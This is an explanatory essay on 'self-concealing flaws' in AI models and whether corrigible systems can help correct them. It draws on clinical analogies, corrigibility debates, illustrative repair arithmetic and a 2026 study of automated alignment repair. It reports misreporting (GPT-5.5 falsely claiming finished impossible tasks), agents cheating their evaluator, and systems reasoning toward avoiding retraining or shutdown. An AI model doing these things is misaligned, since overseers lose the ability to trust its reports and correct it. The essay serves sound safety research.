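Akila Kadambi and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper in *Neuron* that current AI lacks "internal embodiment", the continuous monitoring of one's own internal states. In humans, signals about heat, hunger or fatigue travel through the brainstem to the insula and neighbouring areas, and the brain uses them to keep the body stable. Kadambi says in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* that when a person is uncertain or depleted, "your body registers that". Marco Iacoboni, a senior researcher on the paper, says that without internal costs an AI system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid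 overconfident errors".

If they are right, models lack both a comparator and anything that makes an error feel important. Kirsch and colleagues think patients with anosognosia have a similar problem with failures on their left side.

Kadambi's group offers a proposal and does not test whether giving a language model such states improves its judgement. The supporting studies provide only indirect evidence. In one, networks that learned to predict their own internal representations got better at ordinary classification. In another, simulated agents helped each other only when their internal needs were linked.

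The main example of how lacking a body might limit AI models is a test in which a few dots mark the joints of a moving person. Several models failed to recognise a human figure, and one described a constellation. But the group's 2025 preprint reports that a later Gemini model, which also has no body, did markedly better, though it still failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. Having a body does not prevent overconfidence either, since Kruger and Dunning found it in students.

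Many models carry some information about whether they are likely to be right, which also qualifies the claim that AI has no equivalent of feeling uncertain. According to Kadambi, they lack a persistent signal that regulates behaviour over time. She and her colleagues suggest building such signals for uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and propose benchmarks in which an agent has to keep a simulated store of energy stable while pursuing another goal.

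An obvious test for self-concealing flaws would be to give one of two copies of a model a running confidence signal, damage both equally, and see which reports the damage more often. Emotion would need a different test, modelled on the criticism experiment. Researchers could criticise a model's work on one task, then ask it to predict its scores on several unrelated ones. Criticism would have the same effect on the model as on the patients if it made the predictions more accurate by lowering only those that had been too high. If it lowered them all equally, the model would only have learned to sound modest.

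### Does the clinical vocabulary mislead?

"Anosognosia", like "confabulation", is hard to apply to a language model, which may have lost nothing and may not be aware of anything. Calling a model's wrong answer a symptom suggests a diagnosis when the wrong answer is all anyone has observed.

Research on aphasia shows how comparisons between human patients and AI systems can go wrong. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines attempts to produce the types of aphasia by damaging language models. One criterion, which compares a model's answer with transcripts of real patients, classified a story by an undamaged model, Pythia-1.4B, as Broca's aphasia, in which speech is short and effortful. It classified a larger undamaged model's answer about a sandwich as anomic aphasia, a difficulty in finding words. Another classifier seems to have counted answers as Broca-like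 partly because they were short, including the complete sentence "You have to ask for it!"

In the same paper, a damaged Llama model was asked whether it knew the story of Cinderella and said it was familiar with it. Its attempt to tell the story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The exchange resembles a patient with anosognosia insisting that a paralysed arm works, but the model had said only that it was familiar with the story, and an undamaged copy would probably have said the same. The researchers also picked such examples to illustrate what the damage can do, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

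The best reply to the objection is that an analogy can suggest an experiment without being evidence for its result. Izawa and colleagues borrowed the idea of the film and still reported that it failed. Comparisons with choosing a grip for a tray, or answering as the physiotherapist would, can also suggest tests that a computer scientist might not have thought of. But each test has to be valid independently of the analogy and use an undamaged copy as the control. That control would have immediately shown that the aphasia criterion was flawed.

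This reply only partly answers the objection, because the analogy also affects which tests people think of. Someone who expects a damaged monitor will look for a cue that restores it, when the model may only need training in an ability it never had. The clinical word can also mislead readers who see only a paper's title. "Self-concealing flaw" avoids most of these problems, because researchers can measure the chance of detection in an undamaged copy and a damaged one without deciding whether either is aware of anything.

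## Can a system with a self-concealing flaw help to correct it?

Language models already help developers test and retrain other models, so developers could also ask a model to help repair itself. How much it helps depends partly on its corrigibility, the disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. A system can lack this disposition without any ill will. Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that if training has taught a system a goal that is only partly right, the system will often achieve that goal better if nobody changes the goal, which gives it a reason to avoid further training. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels.

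In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for corrigibility. For example, according to the summary in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the system must not try to press its own shutdown button, and any systems it creates must also be corrigible.

### How corrigibility might improve itself

In a 2017 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system need only be roughly corrigible, because it will then help its overseers make it more so. A system that pursues its own picture of what people want tends to pass on any error in that picture to the systems it builds. A corrigible system with the same mistaken picture can still work out that its overseers would want a more accurate one, so it helps them improve it. He described corrigibility as a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from many starting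 points.

Suppose, for instance, that a system accepts corrections only in English. A developer can tell it, in English, to accept them in every language, and the defect disappears. For this to work in general, four things have to be true:

1. The system wants to be corrected, meaning that its behaviour favours correction.
2. It can find what needs correcting.
3. It reports what it finds.
4. The repairs hold.

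A self-concealing flaw keeps a system from finding the fault itself, but it need not affect the system's wish to be corrected. Suppose a system overlooks every correction written in French and keeps no record of doing so. If a developer asks whether it ignores any corrections, it will honestly say no. It would accept a repair, but nobody knows that it needs one. The stroke patient ED was in a similar position. She was willing to cooperate, but she could not tell anyone that her leg wasn't working because she believed it was.

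Christiano argued that systems could recognise some important faults, because even a system with a poor model of people's wishes can predict that they don't want it to lie to them or to keep running after they press the off button. But a system that never notices the French corrections has no reason to ask what people would want it to do about them. Christiano also granted that corrigibility, if systems have to learn it, will not by itself protect against failures of reliability.

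A system can also report no faults when it has found one. According to figures cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The paper calls this lying. Training a system to be more honest would help in such cases, but not when the system is unaware of its flaw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI that can change itself will fix whatever it currently regards as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent does not necessarily become kinder. Their main worry is an AI with the wrong goals, which would not want the right correction. But the point also applies to a well-meaning system with a wrong standard. It can check its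 work carefully and find no errors, like someone who checks their calculations while believing that compound interest adds the same £5 every year.

### What repeated repair leaves behind

Suppose, for illustration, that a system willing to help correct its flaws has 100 of them, 10 of which are hidden from it. In each round, the system reports the flaws it can find, and its developers remove half of those it reports.

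| After round | Flaws the system can find | Flaws hidden from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 |

After five rounds, about 13 flaws remain, 10 of them hidden. The system's own list has shrunk by 97%, from 90 flaws to about three, while the total number of flaws has fallen by 87%. The hidden share has risen from a tenth of the total to more than three-quarters.

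If V is the number of flaws the system can find, H the number hidden from it, and r the share of the findable ones that each round removes, the number left after n rounds is

H + V × (1 − r)ⁿ.

More rounds or better repairs reduce only the findable flaws. Ten rounds leave 10.1 flaws, and so do five rounds that each remove three-quarters of the findable flaws. An outside check that found and removed only a fifth of the hidden flaws in each round would leave 6.1 flaws after five rounds, about 3.3 of them hidden.

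The illustration assumes that hidden flaws stay hidden. Some might become detectable if a repair improved the system's ability to check itself, which is the best case for Christiano's argument. Repairs might also create new hidden flaws. Nobody knows what share of a real model's flaws is hidden from it, so the numbers only illustrate how the process behaves.

Jeremy Gillen makes a similar argument without numbers in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon find and fix the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Gillen expects repeated testing and repair to solve the detectable problems quickly and then stop making progress. He thinks a corrigible AI could notice a few more problems by introspection but, like its developers, could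 mostly only speculate about how it will behave in new conditions.

Many of Gillen's problems would therefore be hidden from everyone, because they have not yet appeared. An outside examiner cannot observe a flaw that appears only after an AI has spent months redesigning itself, for example. If outsiders could find seven of the ten hidden flaws in the illustration, the other three would be ones that have not yet appeared.

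One reader asked Gillen why the AI could not run into a problem and report it before the problem takes over. Gillen agreed this could happen, but thought most such changes would be quick or messy. Another reader pointed out that people often lose a religious belief in stages, with doubts along the way. If flaws surface gradually, a corrigible system has time to report them, and Christiano's argument regains some of its force.

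Gillen concludes that the whole approach is "near guaranteed to fail", a much stronger claim than his evidence supports. He reached this estimate by imagining ways an AI could pass every test and still go wrong, and he admits that this can make unlikely failures seem too likely. The opposing view also lacks direct evidence. Max Harms, who wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, expects nearly corrigible systems to help their makers improve them, but according to the summary of a podcast interview with him, essentially no experiments have tested his proposal.

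### Asking the same system again

Repeated checks work well when their misses are independent. If three such checks each miss 20% of flaws, all three will miss a given flaw only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the flaw itself causes a check to miss it, the next check will probably miss it for the same reason.

Real checks may lie somewhere in between. Suppose that a system can never find 15% of its flaws and overlooks about 6% of the others by chance. A single check then misses about 20%, the same as before, but repeating it hardly helps:

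| Number of checks | Flaws missed if misses are independent | Flaws missed if the system can never find 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |

Developers could test whether a check's misses are independent by planting known flaws and running the check twice. The second run would catch 80% of the flaws the first run missed if the misses were independent, but only about 24% if the check tended to miss the same flaws each time.

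Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to judge whether the next is safe. Copies of an agent share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If ten papers by these copies rest on one false assumption, anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues consider only unintended mistakes and set aside deliberate sabotage. They do not measure how often the agents' mistakes coincide, so the size of the problem is unknown.

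Asking again can still help a system that is able to find an error but has not looked for it. The chat models Tsui tested corrected many more of their own errors when he added the word "Wait". This prompt helps with errors the system missed because it had not looked, so once it has looked properly, asking again should add little.

### The August 2026 study of automated repair

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that AI agents can repair some flaws in other models with little human help. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, answering confidently without knowing, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results,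 proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator, and then tried again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another would get √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60%. A method that didn't improve the score on one of the tests got zero, however well it did on the others.

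According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, while the ideas of six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they made about 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The best of many noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. But for all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had not seen. The methods that the researchers then tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked. A monitor caught the agents cheating in a small share of the attempts, which the researchers excluded.

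None of this tested whether a model can find its own flaws. The researchers chose the ten failures in advance and used small open models that already showed them. According to the version on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they accepted a model for a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety test, then picked the one with the most room to improve. They told the agents what the failure was, which tests would measure it, and how badly the model had done. In terms of the four premises, people had already found and reported the flaw, and the agents only had to supply a repair that held. The first title describes this more accurately than the website's title because it includes the word "well-characterized".

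The faulty models did contribute to their own repair in another way. About 74% of the methods used text the faulty model had written. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user. A model that cannot report a flaw may thus still behave correctly in other circumstances, and its developers can use that behaviour to train it. This would not work for an ability the model lacks altogether.

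One experiment came closer to self-repair. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the tests covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 had set out to fix. If Claude models share some other flaw that none of them notices, it would not have affected the score. The researchers say the finding does not extend to alignment as a whole.

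Reducing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers rejected any method for Opus 4.8 that clearly did this. For the small models, they rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, and Anthropic's summary says that the accepted ones did not degrade it. The appendix on Anthropic's website is more cautious. All ten repaired models scored lower on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test had only 200 questions, so the rule could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and all ten models passed. Any one drop could be chance, but if the repairs had no effect, ten drops in ten independent comparisons would happen about one time in a thousand. The comparisons were not fully independent, because some of the models started out the same, but the repairs probably did some damage that the check was too weak to catch.

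*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) claims that nobody can correct an opaque system, because nobody can diagnose its failures. The August study suggests that this is too strong. Its agents mostly found their methods by trying many and keeping those that raised the score, without first working out what had gone wrong inside the model. They did need someone to have measured the bad behaviour, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a test for a failure, their agents have nothing to improve.

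### Who else could see the flaw?

A flaw hidden from the person or system that has it may be obvious to someone else, so the strongest response is a check that does not depend on the damaged system. For an AI system, the check could come from people, another model, an earlier version or a tool that reads its activations.

An earlier version of the system helps only if it lacks the flaw. If the latest round of training caused the flaw, a copy from before that round can supply the correct behaviour for comparison. If the flaw came from text that both versions learned from, both will probably have it. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on how past models were built and what went wrong with their successors. It would predict which failures the next model is likely to have, so that developers could write tests for them in advance. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would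 turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. Both are plans for future research.

Tools that read activations work without the system's cooperation. Gillen grants that better tools could sometimes catch problems that do not show in behaviour, and that each one caught improves the odds. But he doubts that today's language models are orderly enough for the tools to find everything that matters. The probes that recognised quantized models needed labelled examples of each version, so they might not recognise an unfamiliar kind of damage.

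People can miss serious flaws too. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. People can improve outside checks after missing a flaw, but in this case they did so only after it had caused trouble.

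Training may also teach a model to make the errors its reviewers miss. If developers reward work that human reviewers approve of, the errors reviewers notice become rarer and the others remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen when AI agents do safety research. The result would resemble the fifth round in the illustration, except that the flaws would be hidden from the reviewers.

Wei Dai takes this worry further in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. The overseers may be wrong about what they value, for example because they refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs. A corrigible AI that learns their preferences accurately will learn the mistake too. Dai therefore treats the overseers and the AI as a single system, which may have a flaw that neither part can see. One reply in the discussion is that such a system could look for mistakes using its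 current best idea of what a mistake is, and remove them faster than it makes new ones. This could work if the starting idea is good enough, an assumption the argument from corrigibility also needs.

### Trusting evidence over one's own impression

After watching a film of herself, ED admitted that she could not get out of bed without help, although she still had the impression that she could. She gave more weight to the film than to that impression. An AI system might likewise learn to believe a reliable test that detects its flaw, even if it cannot detect the flaw directly.

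The difference this makes depends on how much the system trusts its own checks. In the earlier invented example, 20% of systems have a flaw, and a working check catches 80% of flaws but raises a false alarm for 10% of systems without one. Suppose a system's self-check finds nothing, but an outside test of that quality raises an alarm. If the system believes its self-check is as good as the outside test, it should put the chance of a flaw at 31%. If it knows that the flaw would disable the self-check, it should ignore the clean result and put the chance at 67%. Both systems reason correctly from their beliefs about their own checks, but the first will probably tell its developers that the alarm was false.

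The system should not accept every objection, however. A model that abandons a correct answer whenever a user disagrees is also deferring to someone else's view. The system has to distinguish evidence from pressure, for example by giving more weight to tests that have been accurate before. Developers could train for this by damaging copies of a model in known ways and showing each copy outside test results, some of them false. They could then check whether the copy reports the damage when the tests are reliable and stands by its own judgement when they are not.

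The original idea of corrigibility included lasting self-doubt. According to Gillen, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", flags anything strange in its own thinking and defers to its designers. This doubt is hard to maintain because the system has to become confident about many things to be useful, but must never become fully confident in certain parts of its own reasoning. Gillen thinks this combination is easy to arrange in a toy model but would be an impressive achievement in a general-purpose one. A system that tries to remove errors from its thinking may come to treat the doubt as an error, and its case for doing so will seem strongest when its own checks no longer find anything wrong.
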